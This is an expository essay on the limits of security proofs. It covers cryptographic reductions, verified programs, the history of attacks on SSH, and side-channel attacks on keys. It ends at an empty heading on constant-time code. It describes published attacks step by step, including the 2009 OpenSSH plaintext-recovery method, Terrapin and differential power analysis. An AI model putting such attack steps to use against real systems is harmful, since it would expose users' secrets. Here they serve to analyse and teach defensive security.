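# Provable security and the gap between model and reality: cryptography, verified software and what they imply for guaranteed AI safety

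## What a security proof states and what it leaves out

A security proof is a mathematical argument that a system has a stated property, for example that an eavesdropper learns nothing from an encrypted message, or that a program never writes outside its own memory. Some researchers now propose using such proofs to guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Cryptographers and software engineers have relied on them for decades, and some of the systems they proved secure or correct have still failed or leaked information.

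A security proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the system, its surroundings and its attacker. Real attackers target the built system, which can differ from the model. Cryptographers and people who verify software build their models differently.

### Proofs in cryptography

*Technical Perspective*, in Communications of the ACM, recalls that people once considered a cipher secure until somebody broke it, which could come too late for those who had relied on it. To do better, cryptographers first had to define a break, which was difficult. In 1979 Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman published a way for two people to play poker over a communication line without a trusted dealer. A player encrypted a card, written as a number, by raising it to a secret odd power and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. The computer scientist Lipton (2010) recounts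 in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* how he noticed that this operation preserves whether the number is a perfect square in that arithmetic. Nobody could read an encrypted card, but a player could tell which half of the numbers it came from, and the player who dealt could use that single bit to control who got the aces.

A good definition therefore has to ask whether the attacker learns anything at all. Cryptographers usually write it as an attack game, which Shoup (2004) describes as a game between an adversary and a benign party, the challenger. For encryption the game runs like this:

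1. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length and hands both to the challenger.
2. The challenger picks a random secret key, tosses a fair coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and returns the result.
3. The attacker guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so what counts is the distance from one half. This is the attacker's advantage:

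advantage = |Pr[correct] − 1/2|

An attacker that is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.01. One that is always wrong has the maximum advantage, 1/2, because reversing its answers would make them all right. A cipher is secure in this sense if every efficient attacker (one that finishes in a feasible time) has a negligible advantage, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

This definition deliberately does not cover leaks through message length. It requires the two messages to have the same length because ordinary encryption does not hide length. Researchers have shown on an online tax-filing system that lengths alone can reveal a good deal about what a user enters.

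For most practical ciphers, nobody can prove outright that no efficient attacker exists. Cryptographers instead prove a reduction, which shows that any attack on the scheme could be turned into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. For example, suppose a program could always determine from an encrypted message whether the original contains an odd or an even number of 1s. An attacker could then win the attack game every time by submitting one odd message and one even message and running the program on the ciphertext that comes back. A program that is right with probability 1/2 + ε on random messages is also enough. The attacker submits a random message and a copy with the last bit flipped, so that exactly one of the two is odd, and wins with advantage ε. This argument holds however the program works, so a cipher that is secure in the game also hides whether the number of 1s is odd or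 even.

A full security proof uses the same kind of construction to connect the protocol to a mathematical problem such as factoring large numbers. Lipton gives the general theorem that any efficient attack of a given type on the protocol implies that the underlying problem is not hard.

In *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, the cryptographer Damgård finds the term "provable security" misleading because the hardness of the underlying problem is itself unproven. The strength of the guarantee also depends on how much longer the reduction takes than the attack. If an attack takes time T, the reduction uses it to solve the hard problem in some time f(T). Suppose the problem needs 2⁸⁰ operations. If f(T) is about T, the attack also needs about 2⁸⁰ operations. If f(T) is T², the proof only rules out attacks faster than 2⁴⁰ operations, about a trillion, which an ordinary computer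 can perform in minutes.

Damgård still defends loose reductions, with a persuasive example. Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for encrypting with the RSA cipher, by exploiting the error messages returned by the decrypting side, without making progress on the RSA problem itself. PKCS#1 had no reduction. Even a loose one would have ruled out all attacks that bypass the RSA problem in this way, if its model let the attacker submit ciphertexts and see the responses.

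### Proofs about programs

People who verify software begin with a specification, a formal statement of what a system should do or never do. It can be strong or weak. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, takes a program that finds the shortest route through a network: one could prove that it returns a shortest path, or just a path, or merely a list of points that are in the network. Functional correctness is the property that a program does exactly what its specification says. Here is a program small enough to prove correct in a line:

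```
function midpoint(low, high)
    sum = low + high
    return sum / 2, rounded down
```

The specification might require that, for all whole numbers with 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the result lies between low and high. The proof starts from low + low ≤ low + high ≤ high + high and halves each term. To have the proof checked by machine, an engineer writes its steps in a proof assistant (software such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean), and a small checking program confirms that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps.

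Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to be searched. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in the book *Programming Pearls*, but Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explains that it fails on real computers when the list is very long. The program finds the midpoint of the range by adding its two ends, low and high, and halving the sum. A standard integer variable holds nothing above 2³¹ − 1, roughly 2.1 billion, so if low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, the sum wraps round to about −795 million and the "midpoint" comes out near −397 million. The version that Bloch wrote for the Java library contained the same fault for about nine years. The fault affects only lists of about a billion entries or more, which nobody had in the 1980s.

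Bentley's reasoning was sound for whole numbers, but a machine's integers have a maximum value, which low + high can exceed. The usual repair is to compute low + (high − low)/2, which never exceeds high. If the model had included 32-bit arithmetic, a proof assistant would have rejected the original proof and exposed the overflow. A more detailed model often closes a gap like this one, but others remain, because the proof still assumes that the compiler translates the program faithfully and that the processor adds correctly.

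Engineers use the term trusted computing base for everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the midpoint program, it includes the compiler, the processor and the proof checker. The verification boundary separates code covered by machine-checked proof from code that people trust without it. If nobody has verified the rest of the search program, that code is outside the boundary and could call the midpoint function with low greater than high.

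Chlipala argues that engineers can greatly shrink the trusted base. One small proof checker can serve for every kind of program. If engineers verify a program and its processor as a single system, they no longer have to trust the description of the processor's instructions, because a crucial mistake in it would block the joint proof. Chlipala also makes the stronger claim that proving almost any theorem about a program rules out the most common security holes. A buffer overflow, in which input runs past the end of the memory set aside for it, gives an attacker so much control that even the weakest specification would be false. This seems right for faults that make a program behave incorrectly, but such a proof does not stop Spectre and Meltdown, the processor attacks made public in 2018, which use timing to extract secrets while the program computes the right answers. Chlipala proposes including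 timing in the specification and hardware in the proof, but admits that "the buck always stops somewhere", so something must still be trusted without proof.

### The common form of the guarantee

Different as they look, both kinds of proof support a guarantee of the same shape:

*If assumptions A hold and the model M matches the system, then property P holds.*

A security proof establishes that property P follows from assumptions A within model M. Only observation can establish whether M matches the real system. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, illustrate the difference with row-hammer attacks, in which rapid access to one part of a memory chip flips bits in a neighbouring part. Formal models of computers assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, so a verified system can be insecure against this attack even though the theorem remains true.

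Much of the confusion comes from the word "secure", which can mean that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for someone with specified powers. Proofs establish security in the last sense, while non-experts tend to think they cover all possible attacks. Murray and van Oorschot compare the list of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. Experts also find the proofs' claims hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main theorem about the seL4 operating-system kernel well enough to lecture on it.

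A model needs to match the system only in the respects that bear on P. One formal model of ARM processors assigns a single fixed value to certain results that the manufacturer's manual leaves "unknown", although real chips do not behave this way. Murray and van Oorschot judge this harmless for a theorem about process isolation that other researchers proved using the model. But someone could almost certainly use the same model to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is false. Finding the discrepancy meant reading definitions that run to about 7,000 lines.

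Sometimes a proof covers a modified version of a system that nobody runs. Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse it with standard techniques, and they proved the altered version secure. Murray and van Oorschot point out that the proof does not show whether the extra message stops a real attack or only makes the mathematics easier.

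Despite these limits, the guarantee is useful because it lets a reviewer set aside thousands of lines of code and concentrate on the assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot expect it to keep some value even if one assumption in a long list turns out to be false, but they know of no way to measure how much.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The conditional form leaves five places for trouble:

- The proof contains an error, so the theorem does not follow.
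- A mathematical assumption is false, as when a problem believed to be hard turns out to be easy.
- The specification says the wrong thing, and the system faithfully does it.
- A component outside the proof fails, such as a compiler, a library or a source of random numbers.
- The model omits a physical effect or something the attacker can do.

Even the people who write a specification can fail to see that it is wrong. In 1976 Lipton heard Gerry Popek present a large, well-funded project to prove an operating-system kernel secure. Popek wrote on the blackboard a formula meant to express that the kernel leaked no information, and hoped to have it proved in two years. Lipton proved it on the spot. The formula was a theorem of set theory, true of any function, so proving it showed nothing about the kernel. Popek said that they would have to find another formula.

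Other specifications have real content but miss what matters. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented a false alarm in 1960, when the moon triggered a missile-warning system. Smith did not think such proofs should reassure anyone because, in Ladkin's summary, verification does not address the relationship between the model and the real world. A program can meet its specification even if the people who wrote the specification forgot to account for the moon. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, traces virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements.

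Many attacks on TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, exploit components outside its security proof. In *Provable security of Internet cryptography protocols*, Stebila (2018) identifies a "cryptographic core" of TLS that has a security proof and shows where the known attacks fall in relation to it. Heartbleed, a memory bug in the widely used OpenSSL library, was outside the core, as were break-ins at the organisations that issue web certificates.

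A bug in a security proof is easily mistaken for a gap in the model. Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a scheme with a security proof in 2007, and other cryptographers broke it two years later. Lipton at first attributed the break to a gap in the model, because the proof had treated a mathematical structure as featureless and the attackers had used its features. One of the scheme's designers replied under his post that the attack also worked inside the model. The proof had a bug, which the designers had since corrected, along with the assumption and the protocol. Closer checking would have caught that bug, but no amount of checking finds what the model leaves out.

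### Two senses of "unconditional"

Cryptographers call some schemes unconditionally secure, meaning that their security doesn't depend on certain problems being hard to solve, though it still depends on the other assumptions. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) call a system computationally secure if an attacker with unlimited computing power could break it but the computation required is too great in practice, and unconditionally secure if it resists any cryptanalytic attack, however much computation the attacker uses. Information-theoretic security is a clearer name for the stronger property.

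One example is the one-time pad. The sender writes the message as digits, adds a random secret digit to each, and keeps only the last digit of every sum. Suppose an eavesdropper sees a 7. The message digit may have been 0 with key 7, or 1 with key 6, and so on through all ten possibilities. Every key is equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the message digit, and their advantage in the attack game is exactly zero on any computer. The key must be as long as the message, which makes the pad impractical for most uses.

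The argument holds only if the key is random and secret and the sender uses each page of it only once. If the sender uses the same page for two messages, anyone can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages.

Soviet spies and diplomats protected their cables in the 1940s by putting them into a numerical code and adding digits from one-time pads. American analysts had copies from 1939 but did not seriously try to break them until 1943, because they believed the system was unbreakable. According to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a history from the US National Security Agency, the company that made the KGB's pads produced about 35,000 pages of duplicate key under pressure from the German advance on Moscow. It sent the duplicates to widely separated users to limit the damage, but the analysts found the repetitions and began breaking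 the underlying code. They read their first message in February 1946 and eventually read at least part of about 3,000.

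## The SSH protocol: proved secure in 2002, attacked in 2009

Secure Shell, or SSH, is the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers and run commands over an encrypted connection. Tatu Ylonen developed it in 1995 to replace older programs such as telnet, which sent passwords unencrypted. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) reports that more than 15 million servers on the open internet accept SSH connections. More than once, someone has found an attack on SSH, cryptographers have extended the security model to cover it, and years later someone has found another attack that the extended model leaves out.

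### How an SSH packet works

An SSH connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and the server agree on secret keys. From then on they exchange encrypted packets. In the original format, the sender builds a packet in three steps:

1. Put a 4-byte length field and a 1-byte padding count in front of the message, and add at least 4 bytes of random padding behind it, so that the whole fills an exact number of cipher blocks.
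2. Encrypt all of this, including the length field.
3. Append a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that nobody can compute without a secret key.

The tag covers the unencrypted packet and a sequence number. Each side keeps its own packet count, so neither sends the number. If someone alters, deletes or reorders packets, the tag should no longer match, and the receiver closes the connection.

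The designers encrypted the length to make it harder for an eavesdropper to see where each packet ends. The receiver therefore has to decrypt the first block and act on the length in it before it can check the tag, which arrives last.

SSH programs most commonly used a block cipher in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode. With the AES cipher a block is 16 bytes. The sender combines each plaintext block pᵢ with the previous ciphertext block cᵢ₋₁ by exclusive or (⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 where they differ) and applies the block cipher F:

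cᵢ = F(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ pᵢ), and therefore pᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ F⁻¹(cᵢ)

The first block of a packet has no predecessor, so it needs a starting value. SSH used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet.

### What the 2002 proof covered

In February 2002 Wei Dai pointed out that this starting value was a weakness. An attacker who knows it in advance and chooses what the victim sends can tell which of two chosen messages SSH encrypted. That wins the attack game, so SSH failed the cryptographers' definition of security, although the attack seems hard to carry out in practice.

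Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, looked for a repair that would change the protocol as little as possible. In *Paper on SSH* (2002), a message to the group in charge of the standard, Kohno, signing as Yoshi, wrote that they had shown how to "provably fix the SSH protocol". They did not prove the existing protocol secure, because it wasn't. They proved four altered versions secure, and one of these later turned out to be open to the 2009 attack:

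| Variant | What it changes | 2009 attack |
|---|---|---|
| SSH-$NPC | CBC with a fresh random starting value for each packet, and random padding | works |
| SSH-CTR | counter mode instead of CBC | fails |
| SSH-CTRIV-CBC | CBC with an encrypted counter as starting value | fails |
| SSH-EIV-CBC | CBC with the last ciphertext block, encrypted again, as starting value | fails |

Their model extends the attack game for encryption. The attacker can also submit ciphertexts for decryption and see the results, and the decrypting side tracks sequence numbers, so the game covers replayed and reordered packets. Security in this game is called indistinguishability under chosen-ciphertext attack with stateful decryption. Decryption takes a whole ciphertext in one step and returns either the message or a single error symbol. After one error it returns only errors, which represents the closing of the connection.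 The model omits the packet length field.

Bellare's *SSH Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (2006) made counter mode an internet standard. An earlier draft of the document from the IETF (2005), which publishes such standards, limits the proof to the "symmetric cryptographic portion" of an SSH program. The proof therefore doesn't cover the handshake, which became important in 2023.

### The attack of 2009

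Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), attacked OpenSSH, which together with its derivatives then made up more than 80% of SSH implementations on the internet. Their attacker can record traffic and inject data, and wants to read one captured ciphertext block, c\*. Call the block before it c\_prev. The plaintext is p\* = c\_prev ⊕ F⁻¹(c\*), and the attacker cannot compute F⁻¹ without the key, but the server can. The attack makes the server do it and then watches how the server behaves:

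1. The attacker waits for a quiet moment and sends c\* as the first block of a new packet. The server decrypts it to p′ = IV ⊕ F⁻¹(c\*), where IV is the starting value, a ciphertext block that the attacker has already seen go by.
2. The server reads the first 32 bits of p′ as a packet length. If the length is below 5 or above 2¹⁸ (262,144) bytes, OpenSSH sends an error message and disconnects. If no such message comes, the length is in range, so its first 14 bits are zeros.
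3. The server checks that the packet would fill a whole number of blocks. If not, it disconnects without a message. If so, it waits for more data, and the attacker knows that the last four bits of the length are 1100.
4. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time. When the server has received as much data as the length field calls for, it checks the tag, finds it wrong and disconnects. The number of blocks sent reveals the exact length, all 32 bits of it.
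5. The attacker combines those bits with two known blocks, since p\* = c\_prev ⊕ IV ⊕ p′, and has the first 32 bits of the plaintext, or four characters of a password.

Because the IV is effectively random, so is the length that the server reads. This length passes the range check with probability 2⁻¹⁴, about once in 16,000 attempts, which reveals 14 bits. It passes both checks with probability 2⁻¹⁸, about once in 262,000 attempts, and the attacker can then get 32 bits. A blind guess at 14 bits would be right just as often as the 14-bit attack, but the guesser would not know when. A blind guess at 32 bits would be right about once in 4 billion attempts.

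Each failed attempt closes the connection, but some programs reconnect automatically and send the same password in the same position each time. An attacker could then recover 32 bits with at most 2¹⁴ + 2⁴ (16,400) connections by choosing when to inject the block.

The two length checks make the attack harder. The standard recommended checking the length to stop attackers from tying up a server with very long packets. Without any checks, the attack would always succeed, but it would need an average of about 2²⁷ blocks, or 2 gigabytes.

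To test the later steps, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson altered an OpenSSH server so that about one attempt in four passed the range check, and they reliably recovered 32 bits. Against the unaltered server they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had. The 2⁻¹⁸ figure is therefore calculated rather than measured, but I see no gap in the calculation, which follows directly from the two checks in the server's code.

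### Why the theorem stayed true

SSH-$NPC, one of the variants with a proof, shows the mismatch most clearly, because an attacker can win the attack game against it every time. The attacker submits two messages that differ only in their second block, which begins with zeros in one message and with a length the server would accept in the other. The attacker then sends the first two message blocks of the resulting ciphertext to the server as the start of a new packet, followed by a random tag. SSH-$NPC transmits the starting value at the front of each packet, so the server uses the first of these blocks as the starting value and decrypts the other to the second block of the encrypted message. The server disconnects at once if that block begins with zeros and otherwise waits for more data.

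In the 2002 model, the attacker would submit the same bytes as one complete ciphertext and get the error symbol in both cases. The model does not include a server that waits, so the theorem is true, but the variant is still insecure if programmers build it in the natural way. Giving every failure the same error message does not help, since the attacker only needs to see whether the server is waiting.

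Bellare and his co-authors recognised, as Albrecht, Paterson and Watson acknowledge, that SSH decryption can fail at several stages, but they modelled every failure as being reported in the same way. They did not model the server's dependence on a length that it has just decrypted. This fault isn't limited to their proof. Cryptographers had proved that encrypting first and computing the tag over the ciphertext is secure in general, but this construction would be vulnerable to the same attack if the length stayed encrypted.

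### Repairs to the protocol and the model

A British government advisory recommended switching to counter mode, in which the sender encrypts a running counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the message by exclusive or. If an attacker sends a captured block again, the server combines it with a different part of the stream, and the result reveals nothing about the original message. OpenSSH and other programs soon made counter mode the preferred option. They could switch quickly because the 2002 paper, whose model missed the attack, had proposed counter mode and the IETF had already standardised it.

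The old proof for SSH-CTR gave no assurance against attacks of this kind, however, because its model could not express them. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, built a model that could. The attacker can deliver a ciphertext in fragments of any size, the receiver stores them in a buffer until it has as much as the decrypted length requires, and errors in the length, the tag and the padding look different from one another. They proved this bound for SSH-CTR:

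advantage ≤ 2·A(forgery) + 2·A(cipher) + 4·A(tag)

A(forgery) is an attacker's chance of forging a valid tag. A(cipher) and A(tag) measure how well an attacker can tell the block cipher and the tag function from random functions. If each is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the attacker's advantage against SSH-CTR is at most 2⁻⁹⁷. The theorem holds for up to 2³² encrypted messages, after which the 32-bit sequence number would repeat.

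Paterson and Watson concluded that their analysis closed the gap between the formal study of SSH and its use. They acknowledged that this precision required copying OpenSSH's own length checks into the model, so the theorem applies to OpenSSH and not to SSH programs in general.

In 2012 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues generalised the approach to other protocols in which ciphertexts arrive in pieces. They added formal definitions for hiding packet boundaries and for resisting attackers who make a receiver wait for data that never comes. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found that a mathematical slip in the 2012 definition of confidentiality allowed trivial attacks on any scheme, and they corrected it.

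They also scanned the internet for SSH servers twice, in late 2015 and in January 2016. They found 130,980 OpenSSH servers that were probably still vulnerable to the 2009 attack in the first scan and 166,572 in the second. The first scan also found 886,449 vulnerable servers running Dropbear, a lightweight SSH program. Vulnerable servers were a minority, since more than 90% of servers running either program preferred counter mode. OpenSSH's patch for CBC mode also leaked information through its timing, which exposed about 20,000 more servers.

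By then OpenSSH had added new encryption modes. One of them, ChaCha20-Poly1305, became the default in 2015, before anyone had analysed it for SSH. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues proved this mode secure in the corrected model, along with AES-GCM and a version of "encrypt-then-MAC", in which the tag covers the ciphertext. While writing down what OpenSSH's encrypt-then-MAC code did, they noticed that it compared the tag only after decrypting, which defeats the purpose. Their proof covered a version that compares the tag first, and the developers then changed OpenSSH to match.

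### Terrapin

In 2023 Bäumer and colleagues broke one of the properties the 2016 paper had proved. Their attack, Terrapin, lets someone who controls the network delete packets from the start of the encrypted connection without either side noticing, but it does not decrypt anything.

The sequence numbers should prevent this. If packet 3 disappears, the client expects number 3, receives a packet whose tag the server computed with number 4, and disconnects. But SSH starts counting when the connection opens, before encryption begins, and does not return to zero when the keys come into use. The server's signature on the handshake covers only certain messages. An attacker can therefore slip in an "ignore" message, which the standard requires every program to accept and disregard, and so push the client's count up by one:

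| Message from server to client | Server's count | Client's count |
|---|---|---|
| Start of key exchange | 0 | 0 |
| "Ignore" message inserted by the attacker | – | 1 |
| Key exchange reply | 1 | 2 |
| Switch to encryption | 2 | 3 |
| List of extensions, deleted by the attacker | 3 | – |
| Login service accepted | 4 | 4 |

By the last line the two counts agree again, and the tag is valid.

The attack always works against ChaCha20-Poly1305 if the attacker knows the length of the deleted packet, and it sometimes works against encrypt-then-MAC. It fails against AES-GCM, which keeps its own counter. It also fails against counter mode in the form that Paterson and Watson had analysed, because a missing packet puts the receiver's key stream out of step with the sender's. Bäumer and colleagues found that 71.6% of SSH servers supported an affected mode.

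The practical damage was mostly small. By deleting the list of extensions, an attacker can make a client fall back on an older signature algorithm or switch off a defence against keystroke-timing attacks. The worst case involved AsyncSSH, a library with bugs of its own. An attacker with an account on the same server could log the victim into a session that the attacker controlled. In *SSH*, a talk on the attack, the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller judges its practical impact limited because deleting more than one message normally makes the login fail.

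Bäumer and colleagues traced the failure of the 2016 proof to an assumption that both counters are zero when encryption starts. Readers of the 2016 paper could hardly have noticed this assumption, because the paper omits the detailed descriptions of the algorithms and the assumption appears only in a fuller account by Hansen, one of the paper's co-authors. The 2002 proof contains the same assumption.

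OpenSSH's repair, called strict key exchange, makes a program disconnect if it receives any unexpected message during the handshake, and resets the sequence numbers to zero afterwards. With this reset, the real protocol satisfies the proofs' assumption. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 vendors that Bäumer and colleagues had notified had released patches.

### Whether the gap closed or moved

Paterson and Watson's claim to have closed the gap has held up for the mode they studied. As long as its assumptions hold, their theorem rules out every attack that delivers ciphertext in fragments and watches for errors, including attacks nobody has thought of. Enlarging the model closed the gap in decryption, but the security game, like those of 2002 and 2016, still begins once both sides have their keys. The next attack, Terrapin, starts earlier, in the handshake, and exploits the boundary between the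 handshake and the encrypted channel. SSH also kept gaining new modes. The scans of 2015 and 2016 found 199 different combinations of encryption and authentication algorithms that at least one server listed as its first choice.

Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), in *Provable Security in the Real World*, ask whether proofs have made cryptanalysts unnecessary. They give proofs an important role in designing and analysing systems, but warn that protocols can be vulnerable to attacks outside the scope of existing analyses. *Cryptanalysis vs. Provable Security* (2012) compares cryptology to physics, where theorists keep inventing models that capture reality better, perhaps without end. The comparison is apt except that attackers, unlike nature, search for the places where a model is wrong.

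The attacks probably improved the theory. *Provable security of Internet protocols* (Stebila, 2018) lists six definitions of secure encryption, published between 2000 and 2012, that capture increasingly realistic properties. Work on SSH produced the 2002 definition, which includes sequence numbers, and the 2012 definition, which includes fragments. Before the 2009 attack, no model of this kind of encryption had included both fragmented delivery and the errors it can cause. Cryptographers can now check new designs against a model that includes both.

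This helps most when the analysis comes before the design is fixed. As far as Miller knows, nobody had proved anything about SSH before it was standardised. Researchers were examining TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, while it was still being drafted. In 2015 Cédric Fournet, writing for the research project miTLS, described a way to attack one draft by deleting messages from the start of the encrypted connection, much as Terrapin does. The designers went back to resetting the sequence numbers to zero, eight years before anyone found the same flaw in SSH.

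## Side channels: secrets leaked by time, power and processor design

In the cryptographers' attack game, the attacker sees only what an encryption device returns. Real devices also take time, draw power and leave traces in their processors' memory. Any such effect that reveals information is a side channel. OpenSSH's patch for CBC mode had one, and researchers have found others in operating-system kernels, enclaves (protected areas of processors) and quantum devices.

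These cases violate what *Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) calls the secrecy assumption, which is that the legitimate users of a scheme can keep their keys and intermediate results secret while they compute. Many definitions of security depend on this assumption without stating it. A reduction can therefore be sound while the key leaks, because it considers only the algorithm's inputs and outputs and ignores how long the algorithm takes to run.

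### How running time reveals a key

RSA decryption and Diffie-Hellman key exchange both raise a number y, which an eavesdropper can see, to a secret power and keep the remainder after division by a public number. The usual method, square-and-multiply, starts from 1 and goes through the binary digits of the exponent from the left. It squares the running result at every digit and also multiplies by y if the digit is 1. For the exponent 1011, which is eleven in binary, the steps are:

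| Digit | Operations | Result | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square, multiply | y | 2 |
| 0 | square | y² | 1 |
| 1 | square, multiply | y⁵ | 2 |
| 1 | square, multiply | y¹¹ | 2 |

An attacker who can see when each operation happens can read the key from the pattern 2, 1, 2, 2. An attacker who can only time the whole calculation learns that it took seven operations. Four of these must be squarings, so the exponent contains three 1s. If it starts with a 1, it is 1011, 1101 or 1110. For an exponent of 256 digits, knowing the number of 1s leaves far too many candidates to try, so this count alone does not reveal the key.

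*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that an attacker can find a secret exponent by timing the calculation that raises a known number, y, to that exponent. The time each multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. The attacker records the total time for many values of y and guesses the first binary digit of the exponent. The attacker then works out which multiplications that guess implies, estimates how long they took for each y, and subtracts these estimates from the totals. A correct guess removes one source of variation, while a wrong one adds variation because the subtracted times are unrelated to the real calculation. If the calculation has 127 steps and each contributes a variance of V, the variance falls to 126V after a correct guess and rises to 128V after a wrong one. The attacker keeps the guess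 with the smaller variance and moves on to the next digit.

Kocher tested this attack on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120-megahertz Pentium. A multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of only 12 microseconds. With 250 timings per test, the correct guess gave the smaller variance in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88%. After a wrong digit, none of the later guesses fit, so the attacker can notice the mistake and go back.

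Random delays are a weak defence because the number of timings an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise. If 1,000 timings are enough when the running time varies by 10 milliseconds, a random delay that varies by a full second raises that to 10 million, which Kocher considered inadequate. Kocher recommended blinding instead, in which the device multiplies the input y by a secret random number before the calculation and cancels its effect afterwards. The attacker cannot predict any times without knowing the number actually used in the calculation. Kocher added that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

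### Reading keys from power consumption

Three years later, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, put a small resistor in a smart card's power line and recorded the current. If squaring and multiplying draw different amounts of power, one recording can show the sequence of operations and so the exponent. Usually the differences are smaller than the noise, and the attacker needs statistics. Against DES, then a widely used cipher with a 56-bit key, the method works as follows:

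1. Record the power consumption during many encryptions, along with the ciphertexts.
2. Guess six bits of the key. For each ciphertext, compute one bit that the card must have handled if the guess is right.
3. Sort the recordings into two groups by the value of that bit, average each group and subtract one average from the other.

If the guess is right, the difference spikes at each moment when the card handled that bit, but a wrong guess makes the sorting effectively random, so the difference stays close to zero. Each group of six key bits has 64 possible values and there are eight groups, so the attacker tests 512 guesses to get 48 bits of the key, then tries all 256 combinations of the other eight. One example used 1,000 recordings. Suitable measuring equipment cost less than $400. Kocher and his co-authors had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

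They concluded that designers should define how much leakage a scheme can survive, and that reviewers should check the finished device against that figure. Theorists soon took up the first recommendation.

### Masking: a proof that overlooked glitches

The probing model of Ishai and colleagues includes the leak by letting the attacker read any t wires of a circuit during each clock cycle. To protect a bit x against an attacker who reads one wire, the circuit represents x as three bits, called shares: two random bits r₁ and r₂, and a third equal to x ⊕ r₁ ⊕ r₂. Any two shares are random and independent of x. This technique is called masking, and it uses 2t + 1 shares against an attacker who reads t wires.

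The circuit then has to compute on shares without ever bringing them together. To invert x, it inverts one share. To combine two bits a and b with AND, it needs every product aᵢbⱼ of their shares, and adding these up carelessly could put a revealing partial sum on a wire. The circuit therefore generates a fresh random bit zᵢⱼ for each pair i < j and computes

zⱼᵢ = (zᵢⱼ ⊕ aᵢbⱼ) ⊕ aⱼbᵢ

The i-th share of the result is the exclusive or of aᵢbᵢ and all the bits zᵢⱼ for that i. Each random bit enters twice, so combining the shares cancels it. Ishai and his co-authors proved that somebody who knows nothing about x could generate values for any t wires with exactly the same probabilities as the real ones. An attacker who reads t wires therefore learns nothing about x, whatever their computing power. The defence increases the size of the circuit by a factor of about t². They considered it generic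 because a designer has to predict only how much information leaks, not how it leaks.

In *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates*, Mangard, Popp and Gammel (2005) found that the proof relies on an unstated assumption that every wire changes its value at most once per clock cycle. In ordinary chips, the inputs of a logic gate arrive at slightly different times, so its output can switch to a wrong value before it settles. These extra switches, called glitches, account for a good part of a chip's power consumption.

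A glitch can defeat a mask. Suppose a gate outputs q ⊕ m, where q is the secret result and m is a random mask chosen afresh each cycle. If q and m arrive together, the output switches half the time, whether or not q has changed. If m arrives late, the gate briefly combines the new q with the old mask, so the output switches once if q has changed and again if the mask has changed. On average, it switches 0.5 times if q is unchanged and 1.5 times if q has changed. Each switch uses energy, so the power consumption reveals changes in q.

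Mangard then had a chip made to measure the effect, as Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald report in *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations*. It held an unprotected version of the AES cipher and two masked ones. One of the masked versions used a scheme that all three had helped to design and that came with a proof. The table gives the number of power measurements needed to find part of the key:

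| Version of AES | Attack on stored values | Attack on logic gates |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 120,000 | 25,000 |
| Masked, with proof (Oswald and others) | fails with 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Masked (Akkar and Giraud) | fails with 1,000,000 | 130,000 |

The assumption is true for storage registers, which switch only once per cycle, and masking worked there. It is false for the logic gates, where an attacker needed only a fifth more measurements to break the proved scheme than to break an unprotected circuit. When the researchers simulated the proved scheme without signal delays, the leak disappeared, which is strong evidence that glitches caused it. However, the attack on the gates needed a power model derived from the chip's detailed layout, which an outsider rarely has. The scheme differs from the 2003 circuit, but the proofs for both ignore glitches.

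*Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults* (2018), by Faust, Grosso and colleagues, extended the probing model to account for glitches. In their robust probing model, a probe on the output of a block of logic reveals all of that block's inputs, which covers anything a glitch could reveal. A designer can limit what each probe reveals by placing registers between steps, because glitches do not pass through registers. According to *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited*, a version of the circuit from *Private Circuits* spread over two clock cycles was at first the only design with a proof in the new model for any number of shares, while several newer schemes designed to resist glitches had no such proof.

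Even the repaired model is a compromise. *Masking Security Proofs* (2019) describes a more realistic model, in which the attacker gets a noisy reading of every value in the device. Proofs in that model are so difficult that most designers still use the probing model.

### Constant-time code and the attacks on it

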